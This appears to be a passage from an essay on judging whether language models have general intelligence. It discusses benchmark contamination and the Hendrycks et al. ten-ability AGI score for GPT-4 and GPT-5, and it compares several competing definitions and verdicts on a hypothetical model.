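Shieber's argument from physical limits works because a judge can say anything. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so its lookup table is small enough for a model to store. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each take up 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, about as much as a long sentence.

Developers collect so much of the internet that test questions get into the training data by accident, according to one of several philosophers and engineers who discussed the *Nature* article in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Benchmark makers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders can't judge how good the questions are.

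An evaluator can estimate the damage by writing new questions of the same difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of the published questions right but only 60 per cent of the new ones. If *m* is the share that it has memorised, and it solves 60 per cent of the rest, then

*m* + 0.6(1 − *m*) = 0.9,

so *m* is 0.75. Three-quarters of the published answers would have come from a small version of Block's table. The estimate assumes that the new questions really are equally hard and that memorised answers are always right.

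The lookup-table objection also treats memorising and solving as the only possibilities. A model may have seen a question that differs from the new one only in its numbers, or a hundred questions of the same general kind. One contributor to Leiter Reports held that language models can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen. Another replied that with inputs as complex as text, nearly every new question lies outside the training examples in some respect, so calling this interpolation explains very little. It seems more useful for evaluators to test how much a question can differ from known examples before the model starts to fail.

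Maudlin compares judging intelligence to judging fruit. A glance is enough in a grocer's shop, but we would look harder if we knew that many people had been making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, an examination result is good evidence of understanding in a student who has read a few textbooks, but weaker evidence in a model that may have read every past paper. Using different standards for the two isn't necessarily anthropocentric bias, as long as the difference comes from what we know about how each was prepared.

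### A score built from ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had proposed a more exact standard three months before the *Nature* article. They define general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For the list of abilities they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with earlier work on human intelligence. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and added up the results:

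| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are a choice made for breadth. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics together counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score 68. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero for storing memories. With the published weights, a system that could never learn from experience could still reach 90.

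It isn't clear that the human categories apply to AI models. People acquire knowledge by storing memories, so a person who scored 0 for storage from birth could not score 9 for knowledge. GPT-5 can, because it got its knowledge in training and then stopped learning. A zero for storage would therefore ruin a child's schooling, but in GPT-5 it causes trouble mainly in jobs that last for weeks. Ilić and Gignac also failed to get an acceptable fit when they tried to sort models' scores into broad human abilities.

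The ADeLe Team's objection to factor analysis also applies here. Psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ, so the list may omit things that all people find easy but some machines can't do.

Still, the list suits the question Hendrycks and colleagues ask, which is whether a machine can stand in for an educated adult. Answering that question requires a checklist of what educated adults can do, whether or not a study of machines would produce the same ten factors.

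### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any such total is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. Whatever score one model of general intelligence produces, another equally plausible model will produce a very different one, as the three totals for GPT-5 illustrate.

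Their argument doesn't rule out all comparisons. In the invented benchmark table, system A beats C on every task, so A ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. They also say that a single scale loses more information the more weakly abilities correlate, and benchmark scores correlate quite strongly among language models. The case against a single scale is much stronger for comparisons between models and people, or between people and octopuses.

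Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect artificial intelligence to be "strange", with superhuman insight and errors that hardly any person would make, sometimes within the same domain. Their main example is image classifiers, which can be made to mislabel a picture by changes too small for people to see. Critics took these errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

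They conclude that a bizarre error does not by itself disprove general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not prove it. What an error shows depends on its cause. A contributor to Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the possum well but misplaced the labels, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The contributor thought this showed that the models lacked experience of the world. Another contributor blamed the way developers had attached the vision software. An evaluator could investigate by asking the same model in words where a possum's ears are. If it answers correctly, the fault lies somewhere between its knowledge and its drawings.

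The law professor Brian Leiter, who runs the site, gave a harder case. He said models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often have political or economic reasons they leave out of their written opinions. Someone replied that this showed ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. On the generality view, the reply doesn't matter, since the model does badly at the task either way. A realist would count the mistake as ignorance, because a very intelligent newcomer who had read only the written opinions would make it too.

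### Learning to specialise

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects generality as a goal. It argues that people are not general either, because they are good mainly at what their evolution and education prepared them for. The paper proposes that developers instead aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can also do useful things people can't. It would judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, and would not fault one that excels at protein folding for being unable to fold laundry.

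This is closer to Chollet than to Legg and Hutter, because it concerns learning skills more than having them. It still involves generality, since a system that can learn *anything* important has a very general ability to learn, however specialised it becomes afterwards. To test that claim, an evaluator would have to choose a range of tasks and decide which of them are important, the same choices that caused trouble for the definitions of general AI.

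### One model, six verdicts

A model could converse well and solve expert problems in many fields, yet keep no memory of a conversation after it ends, mislabel possums, and do nothing until someone gives it a task.

| | What to test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Conversation and expert problems in several fields | Generally intelligent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | Part of the way there |
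| Marcus and co-authors | Unfamiliar situations, and goals of its own | Not generally intelligent |
| Block | How it produces its answers | Undecided until someone looks inside |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Many goals in many environments, without a total | General in some ways and not in others |
| *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* | How fast it learns a chosen task | Undecided until someone trains it |

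Chen and colleagues could accept every one of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores and still disagree with their verdict. They don't require a machine to match an educated adult at everything on the list, so a zero for storing memories doesn't rule out general intelligence on their view. No experiment could settle this, because the two groups expect the same behaviour from the model and disagree only about what to call it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* article, similarly holds that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so machines have it in one sense but not in another.

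Chen and colleagues disagree with Marcus and his co-authors about both the definition of general intelligence and how models will perform. The Marcus group includes independent goals in the definition, which Chen and colleagues leave out. The Marcus group also expects models to break down when a problem differs modestly from the ones in training, while Chen and colleagues credit models with flexible competence. Before testing a model, both sides could write down how much they expect its scores to fall on newly written problems that differ increasingly from published ones. The test could also include people who have studied the published problems, for comparison.
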